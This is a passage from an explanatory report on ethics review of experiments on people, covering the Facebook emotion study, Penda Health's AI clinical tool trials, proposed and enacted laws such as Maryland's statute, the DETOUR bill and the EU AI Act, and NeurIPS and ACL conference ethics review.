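The same problem arises when a company and a university divide the work. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed which posts 689,003 users saw from their friends. Some users saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative ones. The company counted the emotional words in what those users wrote. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* that people who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, a difference of about one word in a thousand.

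Kramer worked at Facebook. The other two, who did their part of the work at Cornell University, helped design the experiment, but Facebook ran it and collected the data. Cornell's IRB concluded that its researcher was not directly engaged in research on human subjects, because he had seen only results and no information about identifiable people. Cornell therefore did not have to review the study, and the federal rules did not apply to Facebook's privately funded work.

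The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After an outcry, the journal published a statement of concern that the company might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out, but it did not retract the paper.

Facebook's experiment clearly counted as research under the test in the Michigan letter, because Facebook had altered its service to answer a research question. It escaped review because Cornell, which was obliged to review research, had no human subjects in its IRB's judgment, and Facebook, which did have them, was under no such obligation. A university could close some of this gap by reviewing any experiment that its staff help to design, whoever collects the data, but this would not cover experiments that companies run and publish alone.

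The outcry also taught companies the awkward lesson that the experiment became visible because it was published. Facebook was already using an algorithm to choose which posts people saw, and it could have changed that algorithm for everyone without writing a paper.

### The Penda Health rollout

In a more recent case, a company and a clinic did much better. Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. In January 2025 it introduced a new version of AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. A green mark means the model found no problem, and a yellow mark comes with advice the clinician can ignore. A red mark comes with a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes every final decision.

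Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares the two halves over 11 weeks and 39,849 visits, though the two groups in its breakdown add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the other group's, a difference that could easily be chance. Penda found no case in its safety reports where the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

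OpenAI paid for the study, employed several of its authors and selected the doctors who rated the visits. The doctors judged only the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than it improves patients' health.

A second study began four days after the first one ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested almost the same tool in the same chain of clinics. They measured treatment failure within 14 days, including missed diagnoses, the need for emergency care and return visits for unresolved symptoms.

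| | Rollout study | Later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | January 30 to April 18 | April 22 to July 16 |
| Label | Quality improvement | Randomized trial |
| Size | 39,849 visits, 15 clinics | 9,691 patients, 16 clinics |
| Main result | Fewer errors in the records | No significant change in treatment failure |
| Patients' consent | Penda's general form | Written consent to the trial |
| Ethics committee | Amref Health Africa | Amref Health Africa |

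Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favored the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 included no effect. The trial was only large enough to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans got better ratings with the tool, as in the first study. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

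### Who reviewed it, and what they decided

The rollout study was described as quality improvement but still went through research review. The Amref committee approved it, and the 2024 approval number suggests this happened before the rollout. The study also had a research license from Kenya's science commission and approval from the health ministry, the digital health agency and Nairobi County. It is a better model than the Facebook study because the quality improvement label was not used as a reason to skip committee review.

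The committee did not require study-specific consent from patients, reasoning that they would receive the same care as in the rollout anyway and that the researchers would use only routine records without names. About 78% of eligible visits involved patients who had agreed to Penda's general form, which covers research use of their data. Their agreement determined whether their records entered the analysis, but presumably did not affect whether the AI checked their notes, because Penda had assigned the tool to clinicians.

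For the trial, the same committee approved a plan in which research assistants told each patient that an AI tool would assist clinicians and asked for written consent. An independent safety board could recommend stopping the trial. The trial's extra phone calls and recruitment partly explain the difference. But patients' exposure to the AI was much the same in both cases, even though patients in May had to be told about the tool before the consultation and patients in March might not have known about it.

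Penda also ran the tool on the notes of clinicians in the rollout's comparison group, recording its warnings without showing them to the clinicians. This made the comparison more informative, but it also meant that the tool sometimes logged a possible danger to a patient without alerting anyone who could act on it. Penda could reply that it did not yet know whether the warnings helped, and that too many false alarms can make clinicians less careful. A committee should still ask whether anyone would review the most alarming warnings during the study.

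The clinicians also deserved some attention, because Penda tracked how often each of them left a red warning unresolved and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. Korom and colleagues report asking clinicians for written consent only for a survey. If staff count as subjects, as they did in Michigan, a committee has reason to ask whether they can refuse and whether the scores could affect their jobs.

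### When clinical AI needs an IRB

Following current HHS guidance, a US hospital that wanted to copy Penda would ask whether the project involves research, whether that research has human subjects, whether an exemption applies, and whether HHS supports the work or the hospital's agreement with the government otherwise covers it. HHS wrote this guidance before the 2018 revision of the rules but says it still reflects the department's general thinking.

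If the hospital buys an AI tool that other hospitals have shown to work, gives it to all its doctors and checks that they are using it, that is probably quality improvement. If it gives an untested tool to a random half of its doctors and records what happens to patients to learn whether the tool works, it is probably doing research on human subjects. A university that had no part in the rollout and later receives the records without names is probably not doing research on human subjects. SACHRP's comparison of such tools to new diagnostic tests supports these distinctions.

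Under the guidance, a hospital that gave the untested tool to every doctor and collected no data would not be doing research, although this might be the most dangerous choice. Medical device regulators sometimes oversee such rollouts, but they may decide that a tool is outside their remit, as Kenya's did with AI Consult.

### Why people object to comparisons

People's objections to experiments can be another reason, besides the rules, to avoid a comparison. *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, which resembled the Michigan project, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow safety precautions when inserting catheters, and could print the precautions on their badges or hang them on a poster. People generally found either policy acceptable, but many objected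 when the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to find out which saved more lives.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied that averages could create this pattern even if nobody disliked experiments. Suppose half the public rates the badge 4 out of 5 and the poster 2, while the other half does the reverse. Each policy averages 3. If everyone rates the experiment by the option they like less, it averages 2 and looks less popular than either policy, although nobody minds the randomization. In their research on corporate experiments, they found that people didn't dislike an experiment more than they disliked the worst policy in it.

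Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) responded by asking the same people to rate both policies and the experiment. Many still rated the experiment below the policy they liked less, a result that averaging across people cannot explain. But Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis (2023) reported that the aversion to experiments did not appear to generalize. Together, the studies suggest that some people object to some experiments, but they don't justify assuming that the public will object to all of them.

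Some objections to experiments may be sensible. A hospital that runs an experiment admits that it does not know which option is better, and people may reasonably want to be told. They may also suspect that they will be harmed so that the organization can learn something. These are reasons to tell people about an experiment and protect them during it, but weaker reasons to let an organization impose an untested policy on everyone without a similar check.

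### A chatbot's new tone

Suppose a company wants to make its chatbot warmer. The chatbot has ten million users, and each month one in 1,000 of them sends a message suggesting they are in crisis. The warmer tone would raise this to 1.1 in 1,000, perhaps because some lonely users would come to rely on the chatbot, but the company doesn't know this.

If the company changes the tone for everyone, it will see about 11,000 users in crisis that month instead of 10,000. It may blame exams, the news or the weather, because it has no group with the old tone for comparison. If it changes the tone for a random half, it will see about 5,500 users in crisis in that half and 5,000 in the other. Chance would usually shift that gap by only about 100, so the company would have good evidence that the new tone caused the increase. The test would also cause about 500 extra crises instead of 1,000.

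A company can test a change to its AI service or make the change for everyone. Only the test has the usual signs of research, since the company assigns users at random and varies the service to answer a question. If a rule required review only for experiments, the company could avoid review by making the change for everyone, which would expose more people to it and teach the company less.

A reviewer who looked at both plans would first ask what a warmer tone might do to vulnerable users and how quickly the company could reverse the change. The reviewer would then ask about the test, such as whether the company will read private messages to count crises and how bad a result would make it stop. A test can also be too small to reveal harm. With only 10,000 people in each group, the company would expect 11 crises with the new tone against 10 without it, and could easily conclude that the new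 tone was safe.

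## Could companies' experiments on users be reviewed from outside?

A company usually doesn't need anyone's permission to test a warmer chatbot on half its users. Since 2013, lawyers and legislators have proposed several ways to have someone other than the product team review such tests. Some proposals would use a committee of other employees, and others would use a board or public authority with the power to reject a test.

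| Scheme | Who is bound | What counts as an experiment | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calo's proposed boards | Companies that set one up | Research on consumers, including analysis of their data | Calo left this open |
| Facebook's review | Facebook's staff | Work the company treats as research | The company enforces its own decision |
| Maryland's statute | Anyone doing human-subjects research in the state | Research as the federal rules define it | Going ahead is illegal, and the state can ask a court to stop it |
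| The DETOUR bill (2023 version, not enacted) | Online services with more than 100 million users | Behavioral research that tries to change users' emotions | The board could veto the research, and a federal agency would enforce the law |
| Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act | Developers of certain high-risk AI systems | A temporary test outside the laboratory, before the system goes on sale | The test cannot lawfully go ahead |

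### Calo's consumer subject review boards

Calo (2013), a law professor at the University of Washington, pointed out in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* that an academic who wants to experiment on people must justify the study to an IRB, while a company can use the same techniques on thousands of customers without asking anyone, even if it intends to profit at their expense. He gave the example of banks that reordered customers' withdrawals to collect more overdraft fees, and imagined a marketer using data to find when a dieter is least able to resist junk food.

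He proposed that the government or industry first commission a report on the ethics of consumer research, modeled on the Belmont Report, the 1970s statement of principles behind the US rules on human subjects. Each company that studied consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees with training in different fields, such as law and engineering. The committee would fast-track projects clearly intended to benefit consumers and look harder at the rest, such as a study of how long moviegoers will sit through commercials before demanding a refund.

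These boards would not have provided outside review. Calo thought full IRB review was wrong for companies, which have to move quickly, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors. He relied on companies' self-interest to make them comply. A board might stop a bad idea before the press reported it, and it might make customers more comfortable with being studied. If the boards were good enough, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, might also offer companies that used them a safe harbor from legal action.

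After Facebook's study of users' emotions, Calo thought the company would have done better with such a board. In an email quoted in Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy*, he wrote that Facebook would have had "a set of established criteria" and a record of when and why it approved the study. That record would have been useful to Facebook, but it would have helped users only if the criteria were good and someone applied them honestly.

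The fast track is the weakest part of the proposal because it depends on what the company intends. A product manager who makes a chatbot warmer probably wants to benefit users, so the project could skip the closer review, where someone might have asked whether lonely people would come to rely on the chatbot. Calo expected companies to find ways to game the system and called his proposal a thought experiment. Others developed it further, including Jules Polonetsky, Omer Tene and Joseph Jerome in a paper described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Beyond the Common Rule*.

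### How Facebook reviewed its research

Facebook announced a new research policy in October 2014, a few months after the outcry. Two of its employees later described its internal review process in a law journal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process* presented their article as the first public account.

In *Evolving the IRB*, Jackman and Kanerva argued that existing ethical guidelines do not always deal well with the problems industry researchers face, so companies should develop principles suited to their own work. At Facebook, a manager who knew the research area read each proposal first. The manager could approve routine work and send the rest to a group of employees from several departments. Reviewers weighed likely benefits against possible harms, considered whether users would expect the research, and checked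 how the researchers would protect users' data.

This resembled Calo's design and improved on leaving everything to the product team. The question about users' expectations would have been awkward for the emotion study. But outsiders had to take the company's word for how the process worked. They could not read the proposals the group had refused or find out how often it had stopped a project that executives wanted. They also could not check which tests the company classed as research, and a test classed as ordinary product work might never have reached the group.

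### The Maryland statute

A 2002 Maryland law could, in principle, force a company to submit an experiment to an IRB. According to a summary by the Maryland Attorney General, it applies the federal rules to all human-subjects research in the state, whoever pays for it. It also requires IRBs to show their minutes, with confidential material removed, to anyone who asks, whereas Facebook's process gave outsiders no comparable access.

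The law removes the funding limit but keeps the other limits in the federal rules. It uses the federal definitions of "research" and "human subject" (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *Relevant State Law Requirements*), so it covers a company's test only if the test is designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Before the bill became law, the Maryland Attorney General (2002) wrote to the governor that the federal exemptions would still apply, and cited federal advice that researchers should not decide whether their own studies are exempt.

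In 2014 James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, law professors at the University of Maryland, tried to use the law against Facebook and OkCupid. OkCupid, a dating site, had admitted lying to some users about how compatible they were with potential dates to test its matching algorithm. Grimmelmann asked both companies for their IRB minutes. Facebook refused and OkCupid did not reply, according to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*. Grimmelmann took this as an admission that neither company had an IRB. The professors then sent a ten-page complaint to the state's attorney general, Douglas Gansler, and urged him to seek a court order, MediaPost reported.

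Facebook replied that neither the federal rules nor the Maryland law applied to "research conducted under these circumstances". Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* (2014) defended the company, arguing that it had been trying to improve its service, not to add to general knowledge. The article warned that, on Grimmelmann's reading, a company might need an IRB to test two headlines, survey an audience after a film or ask people whether they prefer Coke or Pepsi.

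Two of these examples are weak because the federal rules exempt most surveys and taste tests, and Maryland kept those exemptions. The headline test is a better example because the website varies what people read without asking them. If the website wanted to learn something general about readers, the test might need review, though an IRB could let one member handle a low-risk study and could waive consent. In *Illegal, Immoral, and Mood-Altering* (2014), Grimmelmann wrote that he and Henry wanted companies to experiment ethically, not to stop experimenting.

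Facebook could not easily deny that it had sought general knowledge, because its study had academic co-authors, appeared in a scientific journal and reported a finding about how emotions spread through social networks. OkCupid could more plausibly argue that it only wanted to know whether its own algorithm worked.

Gansler promised to review the complaint and said he wanted to meet the companies. He added that they had already stopped the experiments and that Facebook had been willing to make changes in the past. No enforcement seems to have followed, so the complaint did not settle when a company's product test counts as research.

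The law also lets the state's attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful research, unless a federal agency has decided that an investigation is unwarranted, according to the 2005 text in Justia's *Maryland Health*. Grimmelmann and Henry had also complained to the federal research-ethics office about Cornell's handling of the Facebook study, according to The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014), Grimmelmann's own collection of documents. If that office had decided not to investigate, Facebook might have argued that the state could not act either.

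### The DETOUR bill

In April 2019, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, introduced a federal bill called the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act. It would have banned online services with more than 100 million authenticated users (roughly, people who log in) from running behavioral or psychological experiments on users without informed consent, according to *The DETOUR Act* (2019), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

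The sponsors had trouble defining an experiment. A later version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2021), covered the study of "overt or observable actions or mental phenomena inferred from behavior". Counting how many people click a blue button rather than a green one would fit this description. The bill required users' consent and a review board's approval, so it could have made almost every A/B test without both unlawful. An industry standards body could have declared small changes to layout or text harmless, but that power came from the bill's rules on manipulative design. It was less clear whether the body could excuse a company from getting consent.

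The 2023 version of the U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* was much narrower, covering only behavioral research with interventions designed "to alter or manipulate the emotions of users". It would probably have covered the Facebook study. It might also have covered a test of a warmer chatbot if the company wanted users to feel less lonely. If the company only wanted them to renew their subscriptions, it could have argued that any emotional effect was accidental, although the risk to users would have been the same. A company with only ten million users would have been exempt whatever its aim.

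The bill set strict rules for the research it did cover. Each user would have had to agree to the research separately from accepting the terms of service. Consent from anyone under 17 would not have counted, so companies would in effect have had to exclude them. Users could have withdrawn their consent later. At least every 90 days, the company would have had to disclose the general purpose of the research to the people it had studied.

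The review board could have approved a study, demanded changes or refused it. But the company would have appointed the board, which the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2023) described as "an internal Independent Review Board". The bill tried to make the board more independent. The board would have had to register with the FTC and disclose its members' names, résumés, pay and conflicts of interest, along with how it reported to management. The FTC would also have written rules to protect boards from improper influence. The FTC would have known who reviewed the studies, but these provisions did not require the board to publish its refusals.

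American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* objected that the bill "massively extends" the agency's authority. The objection was serious for the 2021 version, with its broad definition, but weaker for the 2023 version. Congress never had to resolve it, because the 2023 bill lapsed when the session ended in January 2025. The Senate had sent that bill to its commerce committee on the day Warner introduced it, according to ProPublica's *S.2708* (2023).

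### Real-world tests under the EU AI Act

The European Union has enacted a stronger form of outside review, but for a narrower set of tests. Articles 60 and 61 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, set conditions for testing certain high-risk AI systems on people before the systems go on the market. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes sorting job applications, marking exams and judging whether someone should get credit.

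A company that wanted to try out a program for ranking job applicants would have to send a testing plan to the national authority that supervises such products. If the authority refused, the company could not lawfully run the test. If the authority did not answer within 30 days, the plan would normally count as approved, unless national law ruled out approval by silence. The test could last up to six months and might be extended by another six. The company would have to report serious incidents and make sure that people could reverse or disregard the program's decisions.

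Each applicant in the test would also have to give informed consent. The company would need to explain the purpose and length of the test, any inconvenience it might cause and how to ask for a ranking to be disregarded. Applicants could withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. Under the Act, they must not suffer for withdrawing, but someone who badly wants the job may still not want to risk withdrawing. The developer of a law enforcement system can test it without consent if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved and the developer must delete their data afterward.

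Most experiments that people have objected to would fall outside these articles. A social network's news feed or a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because it can affect people's moods. The articles also deal with tests before a product goes on the market, whereas companies run most A/B tests on products already in use. The authority is not an ethics committee, and the Act leaves in place any ethics review that other laws require.

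The testing articles were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for some and August 2, 2028, for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until those duties apply, a company has little reason to seek permission for a test, because it can put the system on the market without first showing that it meets them.

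### Chatbots and companion apps

Recent measures on companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners, have mostly dealt with the finished product. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine, but it does not require anyone to review experiments. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children before and after release. Their answers could reveal a badly designed test, but the order does not let anyone block one in advance.

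The more general proposals for AI do give reviewers binding authority. Drukarch and Viktorova's *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review* recommends committees with this authority over AI projects, and recommends that companies tie budgets and timelines to the committees' decisions. Members would include technical and legal experts and advocates for affected communities. But the paper mainly uses "independence" to mean independence from the project's leaders. A committee of colleagues from other departments could meet that standard and still share the product team's interest in the company's growth. The community advocates would therefore be important, at least if the company could not easily replace them.

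### Would companies stop testing or publishing?

Michelle Meyer, who later studied why people object to experiments, warned in 2014 that the attacks on Facebook could discourage research (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014, *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*). A company could also run the same study and keep the results private.

Under Maryland's law, a company can reduce its legal risk by not publishing its research, because a published paper is good evidence that the company wanted to contribute to general knowledge. Not publishing would make users no safer, and the public would learn less. The DETOUR bill avoided this problem because its rules did not depend on publication. It would also have required companies to disclose every 90 days their research on increasing engagement or sales. But it would not have covered changes that a company made for all users without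 studying them.

Companies would probably not stop testing altogether, because many tests make them money. An online store that can sell more by moving a button will keep testing buttons even if it has to fill in a form. Companies would be most likely to drop tests for harm, which bring in no revenue and may produce embarrassing documents. Discouraging those tests would do more damage than delaying a new button, so reviewers should make approval especially easy to get for them.

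The number of tests is a more practical difficulty. If a company ran 10,000 tests a year and each of a board's five members spent an hour on every one, the board would need 50,000 hours, or about 28 people working full-time. If a quick screening sent only one test in a hundred to the board, each member could spend ten hours on every test and the board would still need only about three full-time people. But if the product team does the screening, it can decide that its own tests are harmless.

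### Who pays the reviewers?

A company could hire a commercial ethics board, as many drug companies do, instead of having its own employees review its experiments. The usual objection is that a board paid by the company it reviews has a reason to approve experiments, since a company that gets too many refusals can hire another board.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested this by sending three commercial boards a plan for a fake trial of an invented surgical gel. Two rejected the plan and one approved it. The test was too small to show how often commercial boards make such mistakes, but it showed that a company might be able to get approval just by applying to more boards. University boards have conflicts of interest too, because their universities want the grant money and prestige.

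The DETOUR bill proposed disclosing board members' pay and conflicts of interest, which would help people spot a compromised board but would still let the company choose it. A stronger rule would have a regulator assign the board and pass the company's fee on to it, so that a board could refuse one project without losing the next one. The company would also have to tell any new board about earlier refusals. This would make commercial boards more independent without requiring the government to review every test, though the regulator would need staff who could tell whether a board was being careful or was merely slow.

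## What have conference ethics reviews and impact statements achieved?

A company that answers to no outside board may still want to publish its research. Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at large annual conferences, so the organizers can ask authors for things that no law requires. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the leading venues, has done this since 2020. It first required authors to write about their work's effects on society, and it now has specialists review papers that raise ethical concerns.

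### The 2018 proposal and the 2020 rule

In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues argued that peer reviewers should require computer scientists to state the negative effects of their work as well as the positive ones. Authors have an obvious reason to describe a new method's benefits but little reason to describe who might misuse it. Peer reviewers could correct this imbalance without a new institution, because they already decide what a paper must contain before publication. The proposal aimed partly to make negative effects more visible to other researchers and to encourage work on reducing the harm, according to Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. These negative effects are largely the long-range ones that a US IRB should not count as risks.

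NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea in 2020, requiring every paper to include a broader-impact statement on the work's ethical aspects and its possible consequences for society, good and bad. The statement did not count toward the page limit, and authors could write that it was not applicable if their work was very theoretical. The rules on rejection were confusing. The organizers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned that they might reject papers on ethical grounds.

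The organizers dropped the separate statement in 2021, after finding that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They introduced a checklist that asked, among other things, whether the paper discussed negative effects. They also expanded a small system of specialist ethics reviewers they had tried the year before.

### What authors wrote in 2020

For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. They counted any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and sorted the 361 shorter ones by hand. They classified 185 papers, or about 10%, as opt-outs. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications. Half of all statements had 138 words or fewer. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, had 4,337 words.

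The statements used more positive language than negative, with an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative" in each. Ashurst and colleagues called this a crude measure, because an author can describe a benefit, such as helping hospitals, without using any of those words.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and grouped the effects that authors mentioned.

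| Subject | Share of 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Use of the method on other problems | 15% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Media, including misinformation | 6% |
| Wider access to technology | 6% |

These figures combine benefits and harms, so a method that saves energy and one that wastes it both count under the environment. Efficiency, the most common subject, is mainly a technical merit. Some authors mentioned no harms. Others praised their work at length and added a harm at the end, such as one paper's warning that any method of its kind might have military uses.

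One team argued that its method was unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology because it only improved on existing methods. That may be true of a single paper, but many small improvements can add up to a large one, and every team that contributed could make the same argument.

Neither study found much sign that the statements led to action. Carina Prunkl and colleagues had suggested four possible benefits: anticipating harms, acting on them, reflecting on them and coordinating with others. Ashurst and colleagues found evidence only of reflection and coordination. They also cited a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, in which 16% of respondents had sought outside help with their statements and the vast majority had spent less than two hours on them. The survey had only 50 respondents, and not all of them had submitted a paper.

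Some authors recommended ways for other people to reduce the harms. But readers can't tell from a finished paper whether anyone followed the advice, or whether other researchers abandoned projects because of what they might have had to write.

### What happens to a flagged paper

Suppose a team submits a paper about a model that can copy a person's voice from a few seconds of audio, trained on recordings of thousands of speakers from a video site. Under the current rules, the paper first goes to technical reviewers, who can flag it for ethics review. The review form lists eight kinds of major concern, including deception, privacy and improper research on human subjects. A reviewer who is unsure how serious the risk of fraud is can tick "deception and harassment" to get an expert's opinion. If the problem is obvious, as with a paper on making autonomous weapons deadlier, NeurIPS (2026) tells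 the reviewer to skip this step and report it to the area chair, the researcher who oversees the paper's review.

The voice paper would then go to ethics reviewers, who sign up for the role and come from several disciplines. NeurIPS (2026) asked each to take up to five papers during a two-week main review period in July. According to NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), they check whether the concern is valid, look for other concerns and judge whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk. They may conclude that there is no problem.

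For the voice paper, ethics reviewers might ask the authors to discuss fraud, explain whether the speakers consented and limit who can download the model. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers also asked some authors to run more experiments, switch to another dataset or document their data better. Authors can reply to these requests during the technical review.

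Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper. The technical reviewers and the area chair consider their comments. In extreme cases, the program chairs, who run the process, can reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science is. In 2021, the program chairs also accepted some papers on condition that the authors made specific changes. NeurIPS can also withdraw a published paper that broke its code of ethics.

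NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. This protects people from suspicion over a mistaken flag, but it makes it hard for other researchers to learn what reviewers objected to or to check whether reviewers treated similar papers alike.

### Flags, conditions and rejections

The fullest figures come from the organizers' own reports, including *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) and a shorter post by NeurIPS (2023). *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) gives that year's results for NAACL, the North American conference on computational linguistics.

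| Conference | Papers flagged | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 of 9,122 | 8 accepted on conditions, 1 rejected |
| NeurIPS 2021, datasets track | 10 | 1 rejected partly on ethical grounds |
| NeurIPS 2022, main track | 419 | At least 103 had no apparent problem |
| NeurIPS 2022, datasets track | 81 | 31 had a confirmed problem, 4 of them severe |
| NeurIPS 2023, both tracks | 502 of 13,321 | None given |
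| NAACL 2021 | Not given | 7 accepted on conditions, of which 1 was later rejected |

The counts are not exact. The 2023 post revised the 2022 figures to 362 papers in the main track and 112 in the datasets track, without explaining the change.

Rejection on ethical grounds is rare. In the 2021 main track, it happened to one of 9,122 papers, because the authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time. All eight papers given conditions eventually appeared. The organizers wanted the process to educate authors, so they would not count the rarity of rejections as a failure, but authors replied to only 31% of the ethics reviews that year.

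The conference also accepted only 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew flagged papers more often. Ethical concerns may explain part of the gap. But some reviewers flagged papers simply because they found the results badly presented, so the flagged papers may have been weaker to begin with.

A more serious problem is that flagging depended heavily on who read the paper. In 2021, NeurIPS tested its reviewing by sending the same 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The other 39 flagged papers were each flagged by just one committee.

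The specialists disagreed too, though less often. When two of them read the same flagged paper, both found a problem in about 39% of cases, neither did in about 35%, and they disagreed in the remaining 26% or so.

Reviewers also missed problems that were easy to find. Late in the 2021 process, the organizers searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons. They also found papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices that reviewers had not flagged. Such a search takes little effort and applies the same test to every paper, so it makes sense to run it on all submissions at the start, as Bengio and colleagues recommended.

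Conference ethics review takes less time and effort than IRB review. In 2021, 105 people agreed to serve as ethics reviewers, and each handled four or five papers while authors were responding to their technical reviews. Authors didn't have to wait months for permission, but the advice came too late for them to redesign a study.

### The checklist and its question about IRBs

NeurIPS still requires every author to complete the checklist, which now has 16 questions. Many are about scientific practice, such as whether other people could reproduce the results. The ethical questions cover:

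- whether the work follows the NeurIPS code of ethics;
- whether the paper discusses both good and bad effects on society;
- what safeguards accompany a model or dataset that people could easily misuse;
- what instructions and pay human participants received; and
- whether an IRB or an equivalent body approved research on human subjects.

Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harms. This makes honest answers safer, but it also means authors can often admit to an omission without having to fix it.

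The IRB question also covers whether the paper describes the risks to participants and whether the researchers disclosed them to participants. The code of ethics requires authors to follow their institution's procedure. If it has none, they can arrange an informal equivalent, such as a review by their peers. Luccioni and colleagues explained that the 2022 organizers did not insist on IRBs because access to them varies greatly between countries. This flexibility is fair to researchers whose universities have no committee, but it also lets a company without one satisfy the code by asking a few colleagues.

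A recent paper shows how much authors decide for themselves. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) tested how well language models plan chemistry experiments. Two labmates with chemistry expertise scored 60 samples of the models' reasoning as unpaid volunteers. The authors answered "not applicable" to the IRB question, explaining that they "considered formal ethics review unnecessary" and had not obtained any.

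The researchers were probably right that their project didn't need ethics review, since the labmates were judging the models and nobody was studying the labmates. But they decided this themselves, which US federal advice on exemptions warns against. A committee might have asked whether the labmates felt free to refuse. Because the justification is written down, a conference reviewer can at least question it.

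The answers can mislead when read without the justifications. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) analyzed patients' clinical notes in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* and reported that they had IRB approval. They answered "not applicable" to the previous question, which asks about instructions and pay. The form reserves that answer for papers without human subjects, but they wrote in their justification that the notes made this human-subjects research. Nobody was harmed, because patients whose notes are analyzed receive no instructions. However, anyone who counted the "not applicable" answers to measure how much AI research involves people would get the wrong number.

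### Practice at other conferences

Conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review. Its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* require reviewers to give a reason when they flag a paper. The ethics chairs then check the paper and send it to ethics reviewers only if they think it necessary. This first check should remove many mistaken flags, which the guidelines warn can hold up valuable research. ACL's *ethical review recommendations* advise conferences to set aside at least two to three weeks for ethics review.

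ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* ask reviewers to look for an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of research on language. This standard stops a reviewer from using one paper to reopen an argument about the whole field, but if most researchers collect data carelessly, a paper that does the same is within the norms. The guidelines do acknowledge that norms change.

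The other two leading machine learning conferences have adopted different policies. In 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) still required an impact statement and offered a standard sentence for authors who had nothing particular to raise. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) required authors to follow its code of ethics but made a separate ethics statement optional.

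### Does conference review come too late?

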